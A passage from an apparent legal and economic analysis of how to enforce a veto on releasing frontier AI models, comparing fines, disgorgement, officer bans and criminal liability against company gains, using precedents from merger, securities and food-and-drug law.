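Anthropic's accounts give a realistic scale for the gain. The company took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day. Suppose a company of this size releases a vetoed model that adds 10% to its revenue, and keeps it on the market for 60 days:

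G = $185 million × 10% × 60 = about $1.11 billion

If p is one half, F has to exceed $2.22 billion.

The 10% is an assumption, and recent launches suggest that the real figure varies a lot. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The data vendor TickerTrends estimated that the company's annualised revenue rose 13.4% between 27 August and 24 September (*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, 2026). OpenAI was already growing quickly, so not all of that rise came from the new model. Its next release, GPT-6.2, seems to have added almost nothing. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

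The table shows the maximum fine each law or bill would allow for the 60-day release, assuming the release breached it.

| Law or bill | Status | Penalty | Maximum for the 60-day release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for a first violation |
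| AI Act, Article 101 (EU) | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $1.5 billion |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Up to $10 million per violation, each day separate | $600 million for one violation a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Bill | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | $1.2 billion |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Bill | At least $1 million a day | No stated maximum; at least $60 million |

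None of the stated maximums reaches $2.22 billion. The model brings in $18.5 million a day, so a company certain to pay the FRONTIER Act's $10 million would still come out $8.5 million ahead each day. The Lieu–Moran fine of $20 million exceeds the daily gain, but it deters only if the company thinks it has at least a 92% chance of paying.

The maximum European fine depends on when the Commission acts. Under EU competition law, the "preceding" year normally means the year before the decision, not the year before the breach. If the AI Act works the same way, a decision in 2026 would use Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The company took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $5.6 billion, and the maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $168 million. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 revenue, which will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches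 the third. The maximum would then be about $1.5 billion. A later decision could therefore mean a larger fine for a fast-growing company.

Even a $1.5 billion fine does not grow with the length of the breach. At p = one half, it outweighs the gain for about 41 days. After that, the company might as well keep the model running, unless the Commission makes a second request and starts a second case. Christoph compares Article 101 with two other EU laws that allow larger fines, the data protection regulation (4%) and the Digital Services Act (6%). On the same revenue, 4% would be about $2 billion, just short of what is needed, and 6% would be about $3 billion.

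Revenue is a rough measure of gain, since serving customers costs money. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%. If the extra sales earned only that margin, the gain would be $166 million and a fine of $333 million would be enough, so the FRONTIER Act's maximum would deter the release. But the company would already have paid to train the vetoed model, and most of its remaining costs would be for computing power. The margin on the extra sales is therefore probably well above 15%.

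### Market position

The sales in those 60 days may be the smaller part of what the company gains. Customers who build their software around a model often stay for the next one. Talented researchers prefer to work for the leading laboratory, and investors pay more for its shares.

Anthropic raised money in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. If a forbidden release raised the value of a company worth that much by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain $1.5 billion, which is more than the extra revenue in the example.

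The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives some idea of how sensitive these valuations are. After the government lifted its controls, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its bad-case estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion towards $720 billion. These are one forecaster's figures, and its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Part of the change also probably reflected fear of further government action rather than the value of the two models. Still, the $93 billion difference is more than 40 times the fine in the example.

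A struggling company has a different motive. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. For a company in that position, a strong launch might determine whether it raises the money, which would matter much more than two months of sales.

An enforcer would find it very hard to prove any of this in court, because share prices move for many reasons. A statute can avoid the problem by setting the maximum fine well above the likely revenue and letting the judge go lower. The Lieu–Moran bill lists factors for setting the amount, such as how serious the breach was and whether the company disclosed it, but does not mention what the company gained. A veto statute should include the company's gain among the factors.

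### Daily fines and published weights

Daily fines suit a hosted model. The company can stop them at any time by switching the model off, so it has a new reason to obey each day. Fines that judges impose for contempt work the same way.

With published weights, it is unclear when a violation ends. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day on which "a violation continues" is a separate violation, and deploying a model means making it available to others. A developer that leaves the weights on its own page is clearly still deploying the model. If it takes the page down after one day, it will argue that the violation has ended, although thousands of other people now have copies. If that argument succeeds, the developer could owe at most $10 million in total, assuming one violation a day. The developer of the hosted model in the example could owe $600 million, even though switching that model off ends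 the release almost completely.

The government could reply that the violation lasts as long as its effects do. Pollution law gives this argument some support. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that each day a landowner's unpermitted fill stayed in a wetland was another day of violation. But a developer can't retrieve the copies of a released model the way a landowner can dig up fill. Courts also distinguish a continuing violation from a finished one with lasting effects, and publishing a file looks more like the second.

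The other bills have the same problem or a worse one. The U.S. Senate bill defines deployment as "an action taken" to release a system, which suggests an event on a particular day. The Lieu–Moran bill applies only to companies that offer a model through an API, a hosted service or something similar, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only published weights.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, so even a court that accepted the government's reading could count at most 135 days (45 plus 90) without a renewal. At one violation a day, the maximum fine would be $1.35 billion.

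A veto statute could instead set a large fixed fine for publishing forbidden weights, payable in full from the first download. It would add daily fines only for failing to do things the developer still can, such as taking down its page, telling cloud partners to delete their copies and ending technical support. Fines that mounted every day whatever the developer did would give it no reason to help.

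### Companies with little revenue

Some laboratories have billions of dollars but almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Three per cent of turnover would be zero for a company with no sales, so its maximum fine under Article 101 would be €15 million, or about half a per cent of the money Safe Superintelligence had raised.

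Three of the American measures would not fine a developer with little or no revenue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply these penalties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Lieu–Moran bill requires at least $500 million in revenue from the technology itself in the previous calendar year, so it would also exempt a company in its first year of fast growth. Legislators reasonably want to avoid burdening small firms and universities, but how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on whether its developer has earned money from it.

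The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its emergency orders and $10 million daily fine would apply to any developer that had trained a model with enough computing power, whatever its revenue. The bill also uses developers' "AI-related development expenditures", meaning what they spent on training, testing and securing their models, to determine which ones count as large. This spending could be a better basis for fines. A veto statute could set the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or 10% of three years' development spending, whichever is higher. For a company that had spent $3 billion over those three years, the second figure would be $300 million.

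A large group might also put its model in a small subsidiary. EU competition law generally counts the whole group's turnover, but Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the provider's own, so a subsidiary could argue that its parent's sales don't count. This could greatly reduce the maximum fine, which Christoph estimates at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Fines for completing a merger too early

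The best evidence on how companies respond to such fines comes from merger law. In many countries, companies planning a large merger have to notify the authorities and wait for clearance. Lawyers call going ahead before clearance "gun-jumping".

In December 2014 the telecoms group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal. It began to influence the Portuguese company's commercial decisions before the European Commission had cleared the deal. The Commission cleared it in April 2015, subject to conditions, and three years later fined Altice €124.5 million for acting too soon. The EU's courts upheld the fine but reduced it slightly in 2021 and again, to about €115 million, in November 2023, almost nine years after the agreement.

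Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, went much further. In August 2021 it completed its $7.1 billion purchase of Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer, while the Commission was still investigating the deal. In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million, 10% of its turnover and the most the law allowed. By the Commission's account, Illumina made Becker's calculation before deciding to break the rule. It compared the risk of a fine with the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed, and considered the profit it might make even if it later had to sell Grail.

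In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review Illumina's merger with Grail, because the deal was too small to require notification in any member state. The Commission then withdrew the fine. Illumina had spun Grail off a few months earlier, so the deal still failed, but not because of the fine.

The United States uses low daily penalties for gun-jumping, which means taking control of a business before the law allows it. The maximum was $53,088 a day in 2025. In January of that year, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million over a $1.4 billion deal because the buyers had controlled parts of the target's business for about three months before they were allowed to. A penalty on that scale would not deter most companies from closing early.

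An AI developer would probably study the Illumina case most closely, because even the maximum fine will not stand if a court later finds that the regulator lacked the power to act. Any committee enforcing a new statute will face that argument. A law that plainly states which models and companies it covers would make a fine more likely to hold up, at lower cost than a bigger legal team.

Delay also reduces the present value of a fine. A company that can earn 10% a year on its money needs to set aside only 62 cents today to pay a dollar in five years. If the fine accrues no interest over those five years, the $2.22 billion fine in the example has to rise to about $3.6 billion to have the same effect. Appeals like Altice's could take longer than five years, though the Commission usually requires companies to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee during an appeal.

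The Commission has been no faster with technology companies. None of its early cases under the Digital Services Act produced a fine in the first year, as Christoph notes. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

### Disgorgement

Disgorgement works better on top of a fine than on its own. The court takes whatever profit the company made from the breach, which seems to avoid the problem of choosing a number. But disgorgement alone is too weak because the company might not be caught, and the fine makes up for that chance.

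The court has to work out the profit first. In Liu v. SEC (2020), which concerned a fraud on investors, the Supreme Court held that disgorgement may not exceed the wrongdoer's net profit and that courts must deduct legitimate expenses. AI developers have very large expenses. According to Nolan, Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, against revenue of $17 billion. A company with accounts like these would say it had made no profit to give up. The enforcer would reply that only the cost of serving the forbidden model should count, and the two sides could argue about that for years. A veto statute could avoid this dispute by requiring the company to hand over its revenue from the model, with no deductions.

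The enforcer also needs a law that allows disgorgement. The FTC used to obtain disgorgement orders under a part of its statute that mentions only injunctions, until the Supreme Court stopped it in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021).

A developer that gives its weights away usually earns no revenue from them for a court to take. It may still gain a great deal, including a reputation, new recruits, a higher share price and customers for its other products. However, the enforcer must at least reasonably estimate the profit that came from the breach, and there are no sales records from which to value a reputation. The court could take what the developer earned by hosting the same model or selling support for it. If the developer earned nothing from either, an order to surrender profits would recover nothing, and the fine would be the only financial penalty.

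### When the company cannot pay

The largest developers can afford any fine discussed here. Anthropic, for example, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Smaller or failing companies may be unable to pay.

Suppose a company worth $3 billion expects a forbidden release to raise its value to $7 billion, and there is an even chance of a fine that takes everything. If the company goes ahead, it will be worth $3.5 billion on average, which is more than it is worth now. Raising the fine further makes no difference because there is nothing left to take, and a company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose.

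Collecting from a bankrupt company is also difficult. In a US liquidation, fines that punish rather than compensate rank behind ordinary creditors' claims, so the government might receive nothing. Bankruptcy does not generally stop a regulator from enforcing safety rules, and an injunction against running the model would stay in force. But the model's weights are an asset, possibly the company's most valuable one, and the bankruptcy trustee would want to sell them. A veto statute should bind the buyer, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would, by covering a developer's successors.

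Some developers might keep the model in one company and the money in another so that the company being fined cannot pay. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, would have required courts to disregard the corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to avoid liability and it would otherwise frustrate recovery. That rule would make a rich parent company liable, but it would not help against an independent start-up whose investors had put in only what they could afford to lose. A bond posted before release would at least guarantee that some money was available.

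Polinsky and Shavell accept that fines fail when an offender cannot pay enough to be deterred. In their account, the state then needs a penalty that doesn't depend on wealth, usually prison.

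## Removing and barring the officers responsible

A ban from office also works regardless of the officer's wealth. The officer loses a job that the company can't give back and no insurer can replace.

### Why a fine can miss the person

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost. The executive who ordered the release may pay nothing and still profit from it. If a forbidden release adds $1.5 billion to the company's value, an executive who owns 1% of the shares gains $15 million.

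Executives who pay penalties themselves usually pay much less than that. *Corporate and Individual Liability in SEC Enforcement Actions* (Klausner and Hegland, 2016) covers misleading-disclosure cases brought between 2000 and 2014 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Executives who settled fraud charges in these cases paid a median of $118,000. Their companies' insurers protect them from most other claims. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth found in *How protective is D & O insurance in securities class actions?* that officers rarely contribute to shareholder settlements, even when the SEC has seriously penalised them for the same conduct.

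Judges or the SEC imposed bans in over 70% of the agency's cases against executives. Many defendants who would accept a fine fight hard against a ban, according to JD Supra's *SDNY Explores Officer and Director Bar*. In a 2007 survey by Deloitte for Britain's competition regulator, companies ranked disqualification as a stronger deterrent than fines, second only to criminal penalties. The regulator had not yet disqualified anyone, so the answers were based on expectations.

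The effect of a ban is hard to separate from the effect of the scandal around it. Klausner and Hegland note that most executives the SEC charges lose their jobs even without a ban, and do not find good ones afterwards. An AI founder whose board and staff supported a forbidden release might not be disgraced in this way, so a formal ban would matter more.

### US officer and director bars

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the SEC can ask a federal judge to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company if that person has broken the main rule against securities fraud. The SEC must show that the person's conduct "demonstrates unfitness" to serve. The judge can attach conditions to the bar and set it for any length of time, including life. The SEC has ten years from the violation to ask for a bar.

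Until 2002 the test was "substantial unfitness". Congress lowered it because judges were refusing bans even for egregious misconduct, as the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Bankosky* (2013) explains. Judges commonly consider how serious the violation was, whether the person had offended before, what position they held, what they intended, what they stood to gain and whether they are likely to reoffend.

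Brent Bankosky, a manager at the drug company Takeda, made $63,000 by trading on confidential news about deals. It was his first offence, but he had given the SEC misleading testimony and still denied wrongdoing. The SEC asked for a permanent ban. The trial judge in the Southern District of New York noted that a court should first consider a ban limited to one industry or to a few years, and imposed a ten-year ban.

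Several of these factors would count against an executive who knowingly defied a veto. But the SEC could not use this power unless the executive had also committed securities fraud, for example by hiding the veto from investors. And the ban covers only public companies, so the executive could then run a private laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence.

The number of bans depends partly on who runs the SEC and on recent corporate scandals. The agency asked for 51 in 2001 and 170 in 2003, after the scandals at Enron and other companies, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. In the 2025 fiscal year it obtained 119 (SEC (2026)), while its 456 total enforcement actions were the fewest in at least 20 years (Sidley (2026)).

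A person who ignores a court-ordered ban is in contempt, but the court can act only if someone notices the violation. CFO magazine found around 2004 that the SEC had no systematic way to track the people it had barred. Marlen Johnson, barred in 1996, later became president of a listed company and signed its SEC reports in his own name. The agency took at least a year to find out, and did so only through a tip. The barred head of a leading AI company could hardly take a new formal position unnoticed, but informal influence would be much harder to detect.

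### Disqualification in the UK

Britain's *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986* covers private companies as well as listed ones. Its rules on competition law are a useful model for a veto because they start with a breach by the company. The Competition and Markets Authority asks the High Court to disqualify a director, and the court must do so if the company broke competition law and the director's conduct makes them unfit to manage a company.

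A director may be unfit for contributing to the breach, for suspecting it and doing nothing, or for not knowing about it when they should have. A safety committee could make it easy to prove that directors should have known by sending its veto to each of them by name.

The ban can last up to 15 years. During that time, the person may not be a director or take part, "directly or indirectly", in managing a company unless the court permits it. Breaking the ban is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and it makes the person liable for debts the company takes on during the breach. A manager who knowingly follows a disqualified person's instructions also becomes liable for the company's debts.

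The CMA can also accept a director's promise to stay out of management, which has the same effect as a court order but is usually shorter. Most cases end this way. Bristows' *Bitter medicine for Cinven* reports that by late 2025, 29 people had lost the right to be directors over competition breaches, and the CMA had gone to court in only nine cases. Most of the orders it won were against directors of smaller companies. The power dates from 2003, but the CMA first used it in 2016 (Freshfields' *The CMA is sending clear warning shots to UK directors*).

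Bans for other misconduct are far more common. The Insolvency Service (2026), which investigates failed companies, counted 1,153 in the year to March 2026, lasting 8.1 years on average. *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us* (Mather, 2026) gives a revised total of 1,158, up from 1,037 the year before. About two thirds of the bans involved alleged abuse of Covid-19 support schemes. A state can therefore disqualify directors in large numbers, but most of these directors had run companies that failed, and few could have afforded the lawyers that a large AI developer would hire.

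In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CMA might pursue a harder target by seeking to disqualify two top executives of the private equity firm Cinven. A drug maker that Cinven once owned had raised the price of a box of thyroid tablets from £20 to £247 between 2009 and 2017. The CMA waited until the company had lost its appeal, which made the case safer but meant any ban would come at least eight years after the price rises.

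### Approving senior managers in advance

UK financial regulation identifies the responsible person before anything goes wrong. Since 2016 banks have needed a regulator's approval to appoint senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The rules now cover most financial firms. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of the relevant area if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It can also ban people it considers unfit from working in finance, and these bans have no maximum length.

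The failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank, resembles a bad product release. In April 2018 TSB moved customers' accounts to a new system that was not ready, and many people could not reach their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready, but they did not ban him.

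Written responsibilities made it easier to identify Abarca, but the penalty came five years after the migration. The penalty also required judging what steps were reasonable. A veto would simplify that judgment, since the reasonable step is not to release the model.

### The Purdue exclusions

The US government can also exclude people from a market in which it is a major customer. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than rival drugs. Three senior officers, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to a lesser offence that did not require proof that they knew of the fraud. They admitted they had the authority to prevent or correct the fraud. A judge fined each of them $5,000 and ordered them to give up a combined $34.5 million or so in pay.

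The health department then excluded the three from federal health programmes for 20 years. Medicare and other federal programmes will not pay for what an excluded person supplies, so the exclusion effectively kept them out of the drug industry. The department cut the period to 15 years because the three had helped law enforcement. In January 2009 an administrative law judge upheld the 15-year exclusion (HHS-OIG (2009)), but an appeals board reduced it to 12 years because it saw no evidence that the false marketing had harmed patients.

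In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusions in principle but not their length. The statute set a normal period of three years, and the department had never excluded anyone for more than ten years over a misdemeanour. It had not explained why these men deserved 12, so the court sent the case back for an explanation. Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in part, was troubled that the department could end careers over a loosely defined connection to fraud.

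A veto statute could use the government's buying power in a similar way, by forbidding agencies to buy from a developer that employs a barred officer. This would matter most to companies with large public contracts. But the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk is a reason to require a court to find a breach first. The statute should also set a normal length for bans and list what can change it, so that a ban does not fail as the 12-year exclusions did.

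### Elon Musk and Tesla

The SEC's 2018 case against Elon Musk shows how little a founder may lose by giving up a title. In August, Musk tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla, his electric car company, private at $420 a share. The SEC alleged that he had not discussed a price with any possible funder, and on 27 September it sued to remove him as chief executive (ABC7, *Tesla and Elon Musk to pay $40 million to settle SEC case*, 2018). He faced a possible ban from running any public company, but under the settlement he agreed to resign as chair and remained chief executive (Dunlop, *Elon Musk to resign as chair of Tesla board but remain CEO*, 2018).

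They settled two days later. Musk stepped down as chairman for three years but remained chief executive, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million. Tesla also had to add two independent directors and set up a committee to oversee his communications with investors (SEC (2018)).

Tesla's shares fell about 14% the day after the SEC sued. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, defended the settlement partly by arguing that a company's success may depend on particular people, and that removing them could hurt ordinary investors. An enforcer trying to remove the head of an AI company would hear the same argument.

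Musk still ran Tesla day to day and owned about a fifth of it. In February 2019 the SEC accused him of tweeting a production forecast without the approval that the settlement required, and the two sides agreed on a more detailed list of topics needing approval. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk's shares, role and ties to directors had given him control of Tesla when it agreed to his 2018 pay deal. The state's supreme court later restored the deal, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.

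Some founders could keep their influence even if they were barred from office. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta because his shares carry extra votes. If a court barred him from office, he could still choose the whole board. Sam Altman had no such votes, but he got his job back as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 after nearly all of its staff threatened to leave. A legal ban would have prevented his return, though the same employees might have followed him to a new company.

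### The named release officer

An AI version of these bans should start by requiring a named officer to sign every release. The officer's certificate would identify the model, list every form of access and state that no veto was in force. Releasing a model without this certificate would itself be a breach. US law similarly requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its accounts.

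A signed certificate would prevent arguments about who made the decision. If Microsoft had needed one for its Bing test in India, the certificate would have shown who approved the test and whether that person thought the joint board had cleared it.

The officer who signs off on releases must have the power to stop one, and the company should not be able to dismiss them for using it. If the company releases a model without that officer's signature, the law should treat the chief executive as having signed. Otherwise a company could leave the post empty so that no one is personally liable.

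### What the ban should cover

A barred officer could return as a consultant, chief scientist or unpaid adviser, so the ban should cover any role with influence over training, testing or releasing models. It should apply at every AI developer, public or private. The person should still be free to publish research and comment on AI, because banning that speech would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

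Voting control needs its own rule, and American banking law already has one. A banker whom regulators have removed may not vote for a bank's directors or use other shareholders' votes. A court could give a banned AI founder's votes to an independent trustee for the length of the ban. The founder would keep the shares and any profit from selling them, which should make the order easier to defend than a forced sale.

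Five years might be a sensible normal length for a bar. OpenAI took about three and a half years to go from GPT-4 to GPT-6, so an officer barred for five years would miss more than one generation of models.

### Suspension while the case runs

A final ban comes too late to affect the release. US bank regulators can suspend a banker immediately if the bank or its depositors need protection, and the banker then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension. A veto statute could allow the same kind of suspension when the enforcer has a copy of the veto and evidence that the model is available. Because the officer would be suspended before a trial, the judge should hear the challenge within days.

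Suspension could end a breach if the model is hosted, because an acting chief executive with no stake in the original decision could order the model switched off. After an open-weight release, suspension would mainly stop the suspended officer from releasing another model.

The company might try to offset the penalty with a large payment to the departing officer. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011) lets the SEC ask a court to make a public company put extraordinary payments to its officers into escrow during an investigation, initially for 45 days. A regulator enforcing the AI veto could use the same power, with an escrow period long enough to cover the whole case.

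### Scapegoats, scarce experts and moves abroad

A company might appoint a weak release officer to take the blame while the chief executive makes the decisions. The evidence on whether regulators hold chief executives responsible is mixed. Klausner and Hegland found that the SEC charged and penalised chief executives more often than other executives, but named individuals less often in cases against the largest companies. At TSB, regulators fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive. Requiring the chief executive to countersign each release would help, as would a rule that anyone who pressed the officer to sign can also be barred.

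If the duty is clear, officers face little risk of a ban, which might otherwise lead good candidates to refuse the job. They can avoid a ban by checking for a veto and refusing to sign while one is in force. Officers who sign after an honest mistake, such as relying on a forged clearance, should have a defence.

The loss of expertise is a more serious worry, because few people have led the development of a frontier model. England's High Court dealt with a smaller version of this problem in 2024, when it let a demolition executive named Brown, who was serving a seven-year ban for price-fixing, become a director of his group's holding company. Bristows reports that the court considered his rare knowledge of explosives and asbestos, his remorse and his minor role in the breach. He had only limited financial authority and had to report regularly to the Insolvency Service.

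A court could let a barred AI officer do supervised safety work on similar terms, without any say over releases. It should be more reluctant to allow this for someone who led the defiance. A short handover also makes sense, since the officer may know things about the model's faults that nobody else does.

A barred founder could also move to a country that doesn't recognise the ban. Some countries might impose their own ban in response. Australian courts, for example, can disqualify a person whom another country has already disqualified. Elsewhere, the enforcing country could refuse to let a developer managed by a barred person sell hosted models in its market. That threat would matter less to a laboratory that gives its models away. But the founder would still have to leave behind a company, a research team and a large supply of computing power, and few countries could offer an equal replacement.

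## Criminal liability of executives and companies

Prison, like a ban from office, is a threat to executives even when the company cannot pay a fine. But prosecutors must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, usually to a jury, and for most crimes they must also prove what the accused knew or intended.

### Strict liability, negligence, knowledge and wilfulness

Suppose a chief executive approves the release of a vetoed model. If the statute imposes strict liability, the prosecutor has to prove what happened but not what the executive was thinking. Food Quality & Safety, a trade magazine, compares this to speeding, where a driver who exceeds the limit is guilty even if they didn't mean to. If the statute requires negligence, the prosecutor must show that a reasonably careful executive would have found out about the veto and obeyed it.

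Under a knowledge standard, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the committee had forbidden the model's release and that the company was releasing it anyway. They need not prove that the executive knew this was a crime. If the offence requires wilfulness, in most US federal cases they must also prove that the executive knew the conduct was unlawful, though not which law it broke.

Addressing the veto to each director by name would help with disqualification and also make the criminal case easier to prove. If the letter identifies the model and the committee keeps the delivery receipts, the prosecutor can show the jury the letter next to the company's release announcement. The letter can also cite the penalty, which makes it hard to claim ignorance of the law. Leaving the letter unopened would not help a director much, because US courts treat people who strongly suspect a fact and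 deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. If the veto went only to the legal department, the chief executive could more easily deny having heard of it.

### The defences that remain

The executive may argue that the veto was invalid. In Cheek v. United States (1991), an airline pilot had stopped paying income tax because he thought he didn't owe any. The Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of tax law, even an unreasonable one, defeats a charge of wilfulness, but believing the tax is unconstitutional does not. Courts are unusually forgiving in tax cases because the law is so complicated. An AI executive who honestly misread the veto statute might have a defence, but one who understood it and thought it violated the First Amendment probably would not.

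Congress can also bar a defendant from challenging an order's validity at the criminal trial. In Yakus v. United States (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who had charged more than wartime price rules allowed, because they could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court. The FRONTIER Act takes the same approach to the Secretary of Commerce's final emergency orders.

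Its provisional orders are more vulnerable because they may lapse before any judge reviews them. The Supreme Court held in a 1987 deportation case that if an official's decision is an element of a crime, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance of judicial review. An executive charged with defying a lapsed provisional order would have a good argument under that ruling. A veto statute could avoid the problem by allowing a quick appeal to a judge against every veto.

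Another defence is that the company released a different model, which may be the vetoed one fine-tuned for a month and renamed. The FRONTIER Act covers such changes, but it covers distilled models only if they were trained "in substantial part" on the original. An executive who honestly thought a new model fell outside that phrase has not acted wilfully. A veto statute could require the developer to ask the committee before releasing anything derived from a forbidden model, and make it an offence to release without asking, however much the engineers had changed.

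The executive may also say that a lawyer approved the release. Advice from counsel can defeat a charge of wilfulness if the executive told the lawyer everything relevant and honestly relied on the answer. Using this defence means disclosing the company's confidential legal advice, including advice from any other lawyers who opposed the release. A large company could probably find a lawyer to write that a veto on "release" doesn't cover a research preview, so this may be the most useful defence in practice. It generally doesn't work against strict liability or a charge that requires only knowledge of the facts, which is a good reason to prefer a knowledge standard.

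The chief executive and the product team may each blame the other for the release. The FRONTIER Act would punish anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, but an executive who merely let the release happen might escape punishment.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

US food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable for letting a violation happen. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, and the jury convicted him but could not agree on the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction and held that guilt extended to everyone with "a responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction which the statute outlaws", whether or not they knew anything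 was wrong. The justices declined to list which employees had such a share and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a much bigger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and traces of them in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The prosecutor responded with a letter the FDA had sent Park in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, and Park admitted that mostly the same people were responsible for both warehouses. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

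The Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. The government had to show that Park had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and did not. An officer can argue that he was "powerless" to do either. If he offers some evidence of this, the government must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought this amounted to a negligence standard and did not object to it, but complained that the trial judge had let the jury decide for itself what "responsible" meant.

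The responsible corporate officer doctrine would suit a release veto better than it suited the Acme case. Park had 16 warehouses to keep clean, whereas a chief executive can stop a release with one message. The FDA's 1970 letter to Park concerned a different warehouse and still undermined his defence, so a regulator's letter naming the model would be more damaging. But courts are reluctant to read strict liability into serious crimes, so a veto statute should adopt the doctrine expressly, as the Clean Water Act does, and limit it to a lesser offence.

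Even a lesser offence can lead to prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster to three months each after their company's eggs caused a national salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not proved that they knew the eggs were contaminated. The DeCosters argued that the Constitution forbids imprisonment without proof of a guilty mind. An appeals court rejected the argument by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

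### Executives who shipped anyway

Norian, a subsidiary of the medical device maker Synthes, made a bone cement whose FDA-cleared label warned against using it for certain spinal fractures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), pilot studies had shown that the cement made human blood clot in a test tube, and that such clots lodged in a pig's lungs. Synthes promoted the cement for those fractures anyway and skipped the testing the FDA required. It stopped only after a third patient died on the operating table in January 2004. It then avoided a recall, which would have meant telling the FDA about the deaths, and made false statements to inspectors.

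Four Synthes executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour as responsible officers. In November 2011 Judge Legrome Davis sentenced two of them to nine months in prison and one to five months, and fined each of the three $100,000. The lawyer for the fourth, Richard Bohner, told the court that the ultimate authority was Synthes' board chairman, whom prosecutors had not charged, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Three former Synthes officials sentenced to prison* (2011). Davis later sentenced Bohner to eight months in prison, according to the trade publication OrthoStreams.

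Norian, a subsidiary of Synthes, pleaded guilty to a felony conspiracy and 110 misdemeanours, and Synthes had to sell Norian's assets. But the prison sentences came more than seven years after the last death, and Johnson & Johnson had agreed in the April before the sentencing to buy Synthes for $21.3 billion.

The Acclarent case looks more like a defied veto, because the regulator had refused permission in writing. Acclarent had FDA clearance to sell Stratus, a device that kept a sinus open after surgery and released salt water. But the company had designed it to release a steroid, and salt water ran straight out of its pores. In 2007 the FDA rejected a request to broaden the label and told Acclarent that it would need a new clearance before marketing the device for such a use. According to the First Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Facteau* (2023), Acclarent began promoting Stratus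 with the steroid in 2008. One clinical study of that use had already stopped because the FDA considered it too risky, and another stopped in 2009 after reports of harm to patients.

In 2016 a jury acquitted Acclarent's former chief executive, William Facteau, and its former head of sales, Patrick Fabian, of 14 felony fraud counts but convicted them of 10 misdemeanours, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000 and sent neither to prison (Citeline's *Fines, But No Prison Time For Ex-Acclarent Execs*). The appeals court upheld the convictions and Fabian's fine in December 2023, more than 16 years after the FDA's letter. Acclarent's owners had sold the company to Johnson & Johnson years earlier for about $785 million.

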